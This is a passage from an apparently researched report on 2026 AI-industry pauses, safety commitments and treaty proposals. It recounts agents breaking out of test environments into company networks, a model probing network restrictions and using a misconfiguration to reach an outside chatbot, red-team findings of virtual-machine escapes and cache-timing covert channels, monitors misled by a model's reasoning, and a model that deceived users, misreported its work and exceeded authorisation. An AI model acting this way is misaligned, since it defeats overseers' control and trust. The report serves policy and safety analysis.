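Anthropic stated that Claude had not exfiltrated itself in any of the three cases it described in July, and that the tests ran on machines with no access to the company's sensitive internal systems. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to its weights, but did not state in its July announcement or August summary whether a copy of the model had left.

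The newsletter post demanded that OpenAI prove no copy of the model had escaped. Its author thought an escape unlikely, but argued that a company should have to rule one out every time a model breaks out of a test environment, just as other dangerous industries have to show that failures are extremely rare. Some replies called the demand baseless because nobody had reported a breach involving weights. The strongest of these argued that a model would have had to move a long way through OpenAI's own systems to reach its weights, which would have set off many more alarms than leaving a test environment.

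OpenAI's later account only partly supports that reply. From 13 July the agents worked their way into the company's internal networks, and on 19 July they gained full control of a research cluster that ran test environments. The alarm did not go off until that day, six days after they started. The cluster was not necessarily connected to the machines that held the weights, and the agents had little reason to take the weights because they were looking for test answers. I therefore expect that no copy left, but this depends on the layout of the network, which only OpenAI knows.

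### Which commitments took effect

One published commitment did take effect that summer, but it concerned another model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It confirmed the critical rating on 1 September. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The pause that followed is covered later.

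OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes Astra as the first model to get that rating, so the research model that had broken into another company never received it. OpenAI defines the threshold there as finding unknown security flaws and exploiting them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The research model had done at least part of this, but OpenAI itself judged whether Hugging Face and its own network counted as "many well-protected systems".

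At the "High" threshold, the framework would not have stopped the tests, because OpenAI's promise there concerns deployment and it never intended to deploy this model. The tests therefore ran without the protections it had built for customers. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during the same test, and the rate was more than a hundred times lower with the instructions and software that it uses in ChatGPT. Anthropic likewise said that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did.

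Anthropic did not report that any of its four cases had crossed a threshold. Its main thresholds concern weapons and automated research, and a model can break into a poorly defended company without being close to either. All four cases depended on a model's tendency to carry on and on an internet connection that should not have been there, and capability thresholds measure neither.

Lowering the thresholds would have helped only partly, because a company has to run hacking tests to find out whether a model has crossed one. OpenAI could have required isolation and live monitoring for every hacking test from the start, whatever result it expected. This would have been much less of a burden than halting development.

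OpenAI has since adopted a different kind of conditional commitment. If its monitoring raises one of the most severe alerts, staff have to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The trigger is something a model has done, so the rule doesn't depend on correct forecasts of the model's abilities. But the monitor has to notice the action, and Mythos 5 showed that a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor. The outside researchers cited by Axios also doubted that better security alone would prevent such incidents as agents become more capable.

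In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI concluded that its framework was no longer enough and that it needed a broader approach. It said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The condition therefore covers a model's inclinations as well as its abilities, although nobody yet has a test of inclination that would have predicted what happened in July.

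## August to December 2026: companies pause and delay

Between the Hugging Face break-in in July and the end of November 2026, OpenAI paused or delayed training or a release three times, and Anthropic did so twice. In four of the five cases, the companies mainly stopped work on models whose weights already existed, so the halt could do little to prevent theft. Only Anthropic's second halt came before pre-training.

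### OpenAI's two weeks in August

OpenAI's first step, right after the break-in, was to stop running its strongest models in research clusters (large groups of linked computers) wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It brought back code execution in a more restricted form fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of work separately to decide whether it could resume.

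On 18 August OpenAI announced a wider pause. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning on the newest models it meant to release. In this later stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them to find weak points, and extend its monitoring. It said it had paused because of the break-in and the early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities.

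Some work stayed on hold after the two weeks. OpenAI would not begin its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs had tested its safeguards and given it more evidence of alignment, but it did not specify how much evidence would be enough. Many Astra workloads also had to wait for more secure environments, with safety research moving first.

The new monitoring also requires extra computing power, which OpenAI put at roughly 20 percent of what the monitored models themselves use. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators.

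Anthropic disclosed its own pause on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after the incidents it disclosed in July, and had briefly stopped its in-house tests too. It had also paused some training of unreleased models, for several weeks according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

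### OpenAI's pause from 20 September to 1 October

On 20 September an OpenAI model was taking a search test that required it to find obscure information without the internet. When its searches failed, it began to probe the network restrictions, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. A filter blocked its direct attempt to contact a public chatbot, but it reached the chatbot through a configuration error. It sent a trial question about France, then 18 requests for help with the task. An automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run manually two and a half hours after receiving an alert.

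If this was one of the most severe alerts, staff took five times as long as the 30 minutes that OpenAI's August rule allowed.

OpenAI had a safety case for this training, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk was acceptable. The argument assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. After the first assumption failed, OpenAI stopped the run, then halted all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. It would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking its own defences.

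OpenAI used groups of agents running on its best hacking models for the red-teaming. According to the company's statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding it from the monitors. This doesn't rule out routes that were harder to exploit or easier to detect. The agents did find previously unknown software flaws and ways to break out of virtual machines, the simulated computers that OpenAI uses to isolate programs. They also found that agents could signal to each other by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI used these findings to strengthen its defences and resumed training on 1 October, eleven days after the escape.

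Frontier models now train in an "offline world" of saved web pages. OpenAI wrote in November that it thought training without live internet access was the responsible choice, given the state of alignment research and monitoring. The company can also stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, which would have helped on 20 September.

During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which recommends requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Unlike a capability threshold, this condition requires the developer to argue for safety whatever its tests of dangerous abilities show. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability makes a model harder to predict, and it doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

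### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

During the pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. It made the decision on 28 September (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always report accurately what it had done, and went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

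According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI planned to find the cause of the deception and train again from the same base model, with rewards for the right behaviour. It had therefore abandoned one version of the model but kept using the underlying weights. Jain said the bar was particularly high for models that OpenAI releases to users, which suggests that a model that fails it may still be acceptable for internal use. Cancelling the release did little by itself to prevent theft or internal misuse.

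Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the cancellation "normal course" on television. In November OpenAI cited it, along with the training pauses, as an example of pacing its development for safety. Both descriptions can be true, because a model that misreports its own work is a bad product as well as a possible danger. The cancellation is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that customers liked.

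### Anthropic postpones its next model

In late November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes him as saying the decision was "primarily in order to give us time" to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. If Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January, it would wait longer. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

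The fullest account of what Anthropic would do with the time comes from Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*:

- Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to security, alignment, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.
- It had set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and planned to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its methods.
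- It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.
- It was replacing outside software with its own, which Claude was helping to write.
- It was improving its training data and reinforcement learning environments, and checking whether major new training methods were safe and easy to monitor before adopting them.

Moving staff to security work does more to prevent theft than the halt itself. Several of the changes should also protect existing models, since the company runs its most sensitive ones in the restricted clusters too.

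Amodei said the 18,000 figure was representative of what AI-driven searches for flaws were finding across the industry, so it may not reflect badly on Anthropic in particular. But the figure does not show how many of the flaws could have given a thief access to the weights, or how many remain. Anthropic had presumably trained its existing models while some of the flaws were still unfixed.

Replacing outside software closes a route that Cathedral's agents had used only weeks earlier to get into Anthropic's business systems. But outsiders will have tested the new code less than a widely used package, so the change may trade known risks for unknown ones.

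Six weeks is also far less than the years RAND expected some measures against the strongest states to take. Anthropic could plausibly finish work already under way in that time, such as moving training into the restricted clusters, but it could not reach SL5 by January.

### The 14-day wait

Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The aim is to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human intervention.

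This condition applies to internal use and gives staff two weeks to test a model before it helps to train anything else. It also slows development a little. If each model took four months to help produce the next one, for example, the extra 14 days would make each cycle about 12 percent longer.

A fixed wait is easy to understand, and easy to check for anyone with access to the company's records. But the two weeks end whether or not the tests have given a clear answer. A conditional version would keep the model out of research until it had passed the tests. The wait may also do little against internal misuse, because the people testing the model need access to it from the start.

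### Did Anthropic pause its releases as well?

News reports of the November announcement disagree on whether Anthropic paused model releases. A CNN report carried by Scripps News opens by saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, but later says that it had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable, its strongest lines. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, describes only the delay to pre-training.

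Amodei's statements about the six weeks, and about extending them, all concern pre-training. Scripps News also quotes him on "costly delays" in launching models internally and commercially. He may have meant that safety work had delayed particular launches, which would be consistent with the other reports. There is much less evidence for a general halt to releases than for the delay in training, and a general halt does not fit easily with the recent updates.

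### Which halts did a commitment require?

| Halt | Did an earlier published commitment require it? | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: two weeks of reinforcement learning | In part, for Astra | OpenAI's own account |
| Anthropic, summer: some training and hacking tests | No | Anthropic's own account |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October: training, evaluation and tool use | No, but an assumption in its safety case had failed | OpenAI's own account |
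| OpenAI, 28 September: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No, the model missed an internal standard | That OpenAI did not release it, but not the test results |
| Anthropic, November to January: pre-training | Probably not | Whatever embedded evaluators see and may publish |

The August pause comes closest to a conditional commitment working as its designers intended. Once OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was "Critical", its framework required it to strengthen its safeguards during development or argue that they were already good enough. The framework did not specify a pause. OpenAI's leaders chose to pause, decided for how long, and included other models.

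OpenAI's leaders also had considerable control over the part the framework covered. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decision. In November OpenAI described a similar arrangement for its new safety reviews, whose conclusions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. Nobody in this process is as independent of OpenAI as an outside auditor would be.

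It is harder to tell whether Anthropic's commitment required its November delay. The company had just declared that it had met its threshold for automating AI research. Once it meets that threshold, Anthropic promises to delay while it has a significant lead, if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes such evidence unlikely. He also presented the delay as voluntary.

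People can reasonably disagree about how large a lead must be to count as significant. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a commentary on a fictional scenario, assumes that a two-month lead would oblige Anthropic to delay. On that reading, a lead of a few months could be enough if competitors were not about to reach the threshold.

Anthropic's promise to extend the delay is an incomplete conditional commitment. It includes a consequence (training does not start) and a general description of the safeguards. But Anthropic has published no test of whether the safeguards are adequate, so readers in January will learn only whether Anthropic is satisfied.

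Two American states tried to take the decision away from the companies. Florida's attorney general asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, and invited Altman to join the request if he meant what he had said about slowing down. California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the California attorney general's claim that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

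### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access like an employee's, and who could compare what the company publishes about a pause with what its staff are doing. Amodei proposed the arrangement for the whole industry in autumn 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had this kind of access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

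That autumn, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reports. METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI. Outsiders could not have measured this from released products alone.

Altman had promised similar access in September. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research would examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR would study alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce would look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire would analyse the inner workings of models during training.

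Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms on which Apollo's evaluators may publish. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

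A stricter rule applies to information from conversations with staff. Apollo may publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings, so readers would know that something was missing, though not what.

Critics thought this fell well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak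 to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

These limits matter most for internal misuse. An employee who suspects an executive would have to tell the company before talking to an evaluator in any depth, and most would keep quiet. The subjects OpenAI announced also concern how models behave and the safeguards around them. None of the four organisations has the task of judging whether a state could steal the weights, or what the company's leaders do with the strongest models. METR is better placed to see whether OpenAI starts or stops its largest training run, since it is studying that run.

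### When a delay is worth the lost lead

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial in a race" in which American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of major Chinese developers. A delay uses up some of that lead, but it can preserve more than it uses up if theft is likely enough. The following example uses invented figures.

A company is nine months ahead of a foreign competitor, and a theft of its weights would wipe out the whole lead. If it delays training by 1.5 months, it can cut the chance of theft to 10 percent. It then has a 90 percent chance of keeping a 7.5-month lead, so its expected lead is 0.9 × 7.5 = 6.75 months. If it trains at once, and the chance of theft is *p*, its expected lead is (1 − *p*) × 9 months, which equals 6.75 when *p* is 25 percent. The delay therefore preserves more expected lead only if the chance of theft without it is above 25 percent.

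The answer depends heavily on how much the delay improves security. Since nine months is 1.2 times 7.5, the delay pays only if it raises the chance of keeping the weights by more than a fifth:

| Chance of theft without a delay | The delay must reduce it to below |
|---|---|
| 10% | No reduction is enough |
| 20% | 4% |
| 25% | 10% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 75% | 70% |

Even perfect security would not make up for the lost time if the risk of theft is already below about 17 percent. If the risk is very high, a small improvement is enough to justify the delay, because the company can expect to keep little of its lead anyway. Someone who believes that a determined state could take the weights almost at will can still favour the delay, as long as six weeks of work would reduce the risk at all. RAND's estimate of how long the strongest measures take is a reason to doubt that six weeks would reduce it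 by much.

Several assumptions in the example could be wrong. A thief would need enough computing power to use the model, and would not automatically learn how to build the next one. If theft erased only two-thirds of the company's lead, the break-even risk would rise from 25 to 33 percent. The delay might also set the company back by less than 1.5 months, because staff can keep improving existing models in the meantime. If it set the company back by 0.75 months, the break-even risk would fall to 17.5 percent. With a six-month lead and the other original assumptions unchanged, the break-even risk would be 32.5 percent.

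The calculation also counts only a company's lead. It omits the harm a thief could do to other people with an unguarded model, which would favour waiting even at a lower risk. It also omits better alignment, which was half of Anthropic's reason for the delay, and the benefits people would have had from an earlier model. It leaves out American competitors, who get closer during the delay whether or not anybody steals anything. Finally, it assumes that a lead is good for the world, a point on which Anthropic and its critics disagree.

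### How people judged the delay

The most favourable interpretation is that Anthropic made a real sacrifice for safety although no rule or accident forced it to. Six weeks is a large part of a lead of a few months, and the company delayed the step that is hardest to undo. The delay also makes a later rule easier to defend, because a company that has waited voluntarily can show that waiting is practical. Amodei's general strategy relies on such examples, which he expects competitors to copy as they compete for staff and customers.

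Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. A share price can move for many reasons in one day, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay. It is slight evidence against the fear that stopping would drive money to competitors, though Karnofsky, who expressed that fear in February, was discussing a much longer halt.

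Mowshowitz supported most of the essay's proposals for legislation, but objected that Amodei had not explained why he believed careful companies could build AI safely, or how he would find out if he was wrong. Amodei had promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, which is also a conditional commitment, with the chief executive's own belief as the threshold. Mowshowitz also thought that Anthropic's safety practices were still "woefully inadequate" as a standard for others to copy.

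In September, when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, he had proposed that Anthropic, which he thought was ahead, reciprocate by holding back its next large models until about the end of the year unless somebody caught up. Such a halt would have been visible to everyone and would have eased the pressure on OpenAI. Anthropic instead updated its strongest models and later delayed training. A training delay protects better against theft of the next model, but competitors find it harder to observe and so have less reason to respond in kind.

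Within hours of Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders made a similar complaint about their own pause. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the pause had hurt the company competitively. They had paused without knowing whether other laboratories kept to comparable standards, and they wanted common standards so that the more careful companies would not be at a disadvantage.

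## 2023 to 2026: agreements between companies and between states

OpenAI's leaders complained that they had paused without knowing what other laboratories were doing. An agreement could solve this problem if every developer stopped at the same time, so that none fell behind, and if they could check on each other instead of relying on trust.

The company in the earlier example is nine months ahead of a foreign competitor and can cut the chance of theft to 10 percent by delaying for 1.5 months. If it delays alone, its lead shrinks to 7.5 months, so delaying increases its expected lead only if the chance of theft would otherwise be above 25 percent. If the competitor waits too, the company keeps its nine-month lead, and its expected lead is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 months. Delaying then increases the expected lead whenever it reduces the risk of theft at all. But this depends on the competitor keeping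 its word, and the competitor may also be the most likely thief.

### Thieves inside and outside the agreement

Anthropic recommends that, once models can automate AI research, developers across the industry secure their weights against the strongest plausible attackers that are not part of a credible, industry-wide safety regime. Companies and states in the regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights".

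The reasoning is presumably that theft does the most harm when the thief ignores the owner's safeguards. A thief held to the same standards would have to guard the copy and restrict its use much as the owner did. This works only if the rules cover stolen copies and inspectors can find them.

If the regime worked and included every state with a leading hacking group, the strongest remaining attacker might be a crime syndicate. Developers might then need only SL3 instead of the SL4 that Anthropic recommends, which would save a great deal of effort. Karnofsky doubted that any company could build security against states in time without pausing, so an agreement might be quicker to reach than that level of security.

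Several attackers would remain, though. If even one capable state refused to join, the requirement would return to SL4. Criminals and terrorists would be as dangerous as before, and the agreement would not bind a model trying to copy itself. Anthropic also recommends strict controls on insiders regardless of who joins.

A signatory that cheats may be the worst case, because the other signatories have lowered their defences against it. A company that relaxed its security when a rival state signed could not quickly restore it. Anthropic does not define a "credible" regime, but a careful company would probably want to see inspectors catch a cheater before it stopped guarding against the other members.

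### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Proposals for international agreements multiplied after 2023. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews them and recommends a treaty of its own. The Existential Risk Observatory, where Scholefield and Barten work, had first proposed this treaty in Time magazine the year before (Existential Risk Observatory, *New AI safety treaty paper out!*).

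Most of the earlier proposals limit how much computation a developer may use in training without oversight. Their limits range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, all below the 10^26 in California's law. Some would let only a joint international laboratory train models above a second, higher limit. The laboratory would end the race among its members, but it would also hold the weights that outsiders would most want to steal. Scholefield and colleagues make no exception for such a laboratory.

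Their treaty would work like this:

1. AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test models, set a threshold of computing power and revise it as methods improve.
2. A developer training a model above the threshold has to let public evaluators examine its inner workings, at intervals that the institutes approve. The institutes may also demand a safety case.
3. If the institutes find that the model poses an unacceptable risk, the states in the treaty must make sure that its development stops. The risk could come from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use.
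4. Separate auditors, possibly from accredited private firms, check the developer's security, risk management and safety culture.
5. Governments look for hidden training through customs and financial records, satellite images, energy use and inspections. Cloud companies check who their customers are and report how much computing power they use.

The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and Scholefield and colleagues think it would be effective only if both the United States and China took part. The treaty has all four parts of a conditional commitment, and under it the developer no longer judges its own model.

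Testing a model in depth can require security clearance, so each country's AI safety institute may be able to examine only models from its own country, and the others would have to accept its results. A government that wanted its companies to win could put pressure on its institute. Scholefield and colleagues also wrote that China had no official institute, though five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

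The treaty also leaves a gap in the burden of proof. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but a pause follows only if they determine that it does. The treaty's provisions don't settle whether a developer may continue with a model in Karnofsky's grey zone, which would meet neither condition.

The review covers two ways of dealing with such doubt. The researcher Luca Righetti recommends tests so convincing that policymakers would act on the results, such as a randomised trial of whether novices can make a biological weapon with a model's help. Anthropic later supported a trial of this kind, and the result was ambiguous. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted treaty proposals, would make developers prove that their models are safe. Their rule would close the gap, but it would also stop some harmless models, perhaps for a long time, because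 nobody yet knows how to prove a model safe.

A pause would apply to the development of the model in question, but the provisions do not require the developer to stop using it internally, and its weights would still exist. Scholefield and colleagues do not propose a penalty for a state that fails to enforce a pause. They hope to attract members through trade and a share in the benefits of AI, partly because research on past treaties found that those on trade and finance, with means of enforcement, had worked best. They also discuss a proposal for member states to restrict trade in AI products with countries that do not meet international standards.

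### The draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that artificial superintelligence would kill everybody if anyone built it with anything like present methods. They published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* online to accompany the book, offering it as an illustration and stressing that they are not policymakers. The draft is mostly a ban, with conditional provisions for smaller models.

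| | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | National AI safety institutes | A new International Superintelligence Agency, overseen by a 15-member council |
| Training that needs oversight | Anything above a threshold that the institutes choose | From 10^22 to 10^24 operations |
| Training banned outright | None | Above 10^24 operations, or above 10^23 for further training of an existing model |
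| What triggers a pause | A finding of unacceptable risk | "Worrisome" abilities or behaviour during a monitored run |
| What stops | Development of that model | That training run, or a whole class of runs |
| Who enforces it | Each state, on its own developers | States and the agency's inspectors, with sabotage or military force as a last resort |

The ban covers every leading model of recent years. The agency could make exceptions, such as for safety tests or medical technology, if two-thirds of its council agreed. A run in the middle band could go ahead if the agency did not reply within 30 days, although the agency could extend that deadline.

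The draft relies on controlling chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a facility that the agency monitors. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so a hidden cluster of that size would have to run continuously for about two years to reach 10^24 operations.

The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

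Members with credible evidence that a country was building superintelligence could sabotage or bomb its data centres, even if that country had never joined the treaty, though normally only after trying sanctions and similar measures. This goes much further than Scholefield and colleagues do in dealing with outsiders. A false report of secret training could therefore start a war, and few governments would readily sign a treaty that obliged them not to retaliate against such an attack.

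### How the two treaties deal with each danger

The conditional treaty addresses theft more directly, through its security audits, but it sets no minimum level of security. The draft has no article requiring developers to protect the weights they already have. Chip controls would make it hard for a thief to train a stronger successor, but not to misuse the stolen model.

Suppose a terrorist group steals a model with a trillion weights and wants to remove its refusals. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so fine-tuning on a million tokens takes about 6 × 10^18 operations. That is less than a thousandth of the 10^22 at which the draft's reporting begins. At one byte per weight, the model takes up one terabyte, which fits in the roughly 1.3 terabytes of memory on 16 H100s. The group could therefore alter the model and run a slow copy of it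 without coming under any of the draft's monitoring rules, and one such copy may be enough for help with weapons.

Both treaties are weak against misuse by the developer. Scholefield and colleagues include malicious use among the grounds for a pause, and their audits of risk management might expose a careless company, but a chief executive secretly planning to misuse a model would be harder to catch. The Existential Risk Observatory describes its treaty as mainly a response to loss of control, and left the geopolitical risks of a superintelligence that does what its owners intend for possible later work.

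The draft would prevent companies from training the kind of model that a small group might need for a coup. It would also protect whistleblowers well, by cancelling contracts that silence them and offering them asylum. But this protection covers reports of treaty violations and threats of human extinction, and an executive could misuse an existing model without violating the treaty or threatening human extinction. Governments would enforce both treaties, so neither offers much protection from a government that misuses a model.

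The draft treaty protects best against a model that copies itself out. Wherever inspectors monitored every large cluster, an escaped copy of a big model would have few places to run at scale unnoticed. The conditional treaty might also help, because a copy that rented computing power would need to pass a cloud company's identity checks, though a human accomplice could do that for it. Neither treaty would prevent the model from escaping, so the developer would still need isolation and monitoring inside the company.

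### How theft can undo an agreement

During a halt, outsiders can continue developing AI and may try to steal the best model. Suppose that State A halts its AI development for 12 months under an agreement. State B has not joined and would need 18 months to match A's best model on its own, so it would still be six months behind when the halt ends. If B steals the model after three months, it catches up at once and can gain a nine-month lead by building on the model during the rest of the halt.

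If A had never stopped, it would have lost its lead through the theft but continued from the same point as B. The halt makes the loss worse because B builds on A's work while A is stopped. A state that expects its model to be stolen therefore has a good reason not to sign, so stopping depends partly on security against theft.

The problem is greatest with a model that can do AI research. If the stolen model doubles B's pace, B makes as much progress in the remaining nine months as it would otherwise have made in 18. Such a model is also the most likely to lead A to halt, because it could start a rapid and poorly understood series of improvements. The case for an agreement therefore grows with the damage a theft would do.

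A thief who steals a research model still needs chips to run experiments and train its successor, which limits the damage. If that training takes the developer four months, a thief with a fifth of the developer's computing power would need about 20. An agreement that controls large clusters is therefore more resistant to theft than one that controls only what developers do with their models. It is also easier to check, because a state can show inspectors its data centres but cannot prove that it has no copy of a file.

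Suspicion of theft alone may break an agreement. If A's government believes that B has the model, it will be under pressure to resume development, whether or not the theft happened.

Some people think that theft, or at least shared access, could calm a race by showing each state how far ahead its rival is. A state that does not know may assume the worst and speed up. Arms control treaties work partly by letting each side count the other's weapons. But stealing a research model, unlike counting missiles, also helps the thief build the next one. States could get some of the same reassurance by letting each other query their best models without handing over the weights. Each would then have to trust that the other had offered its best model and had not weakened it.

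Inspections can also create opportunities for theft. Under the draft treaty, the agency could ask for copies of models in training, so its security would have to match that of the best-protected developer. The draft promises "robust security practices" but doesn't specify a level.

### The White House accord of 29 September 2026

The companies and the American government reached a much looser agreement on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The signing followed a White House summit, held after company leaders had suggested slowing development.

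Each company undertook to put in place four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, during training as well as deployment. They cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
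3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company deals with what they find.

The accord has no legal force and sets no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement doesn't create a common auditor or specify a testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

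Because the controls begin during training, the accord covers some of the period before release. The clause on unintended access also closely fits the Hugging Face break-in. A company that kept this promise would be better prepared for a model that tried to escape.

None of the four layers mentions theft of weights or misuse by staff or leaders. They list "cybersecurity" as one of the areas in which companies monitor their models, alongside biological and chemical threats, but they do not specify how well companies must guard their own systems. The board committee might restrain a chief executive if it is independent enough, but its task is to oversee controls on models.

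No layer of the accord requires a company to stop training. A company must fix the problems its auditors find, but it can keep training in the meantime. Of the four parts of a conditional commitment, the accord covers only safeguards, in general terms, and leaves out the threshold, the test and the consequence. It therefore does not reduce the penalty for stopping alone, because a company that halted on its auditor's advice would have no assurance that the other five would wait.

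Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms for Axios as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord might still become the basis for stricter rules, since it is easier to give auditors and board committees legal powers once they exist. But politicians could also take the accord as a reason to put off legislation, a concern the Federation of American Scientists raised about company policies in 2024.

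### Amodei's three steps and five principles

Dario Amodei signed the accord for Anthropic, but his own proposals go well beyond it. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been improving much faster since the summer because models were helping to build their successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a large group of agents could act together against outsiders. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a similar group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

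He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He thought an extra year or two would now be useful.

He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, as Anthropic was committing to do by itself.
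- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

The evaluators come first because they could confirm that a company is keeping to a shared limit, which would give its competitors the assurance that OpenAI's leaders said was lacking. They would not detect a secret project in a country that did not admit them.

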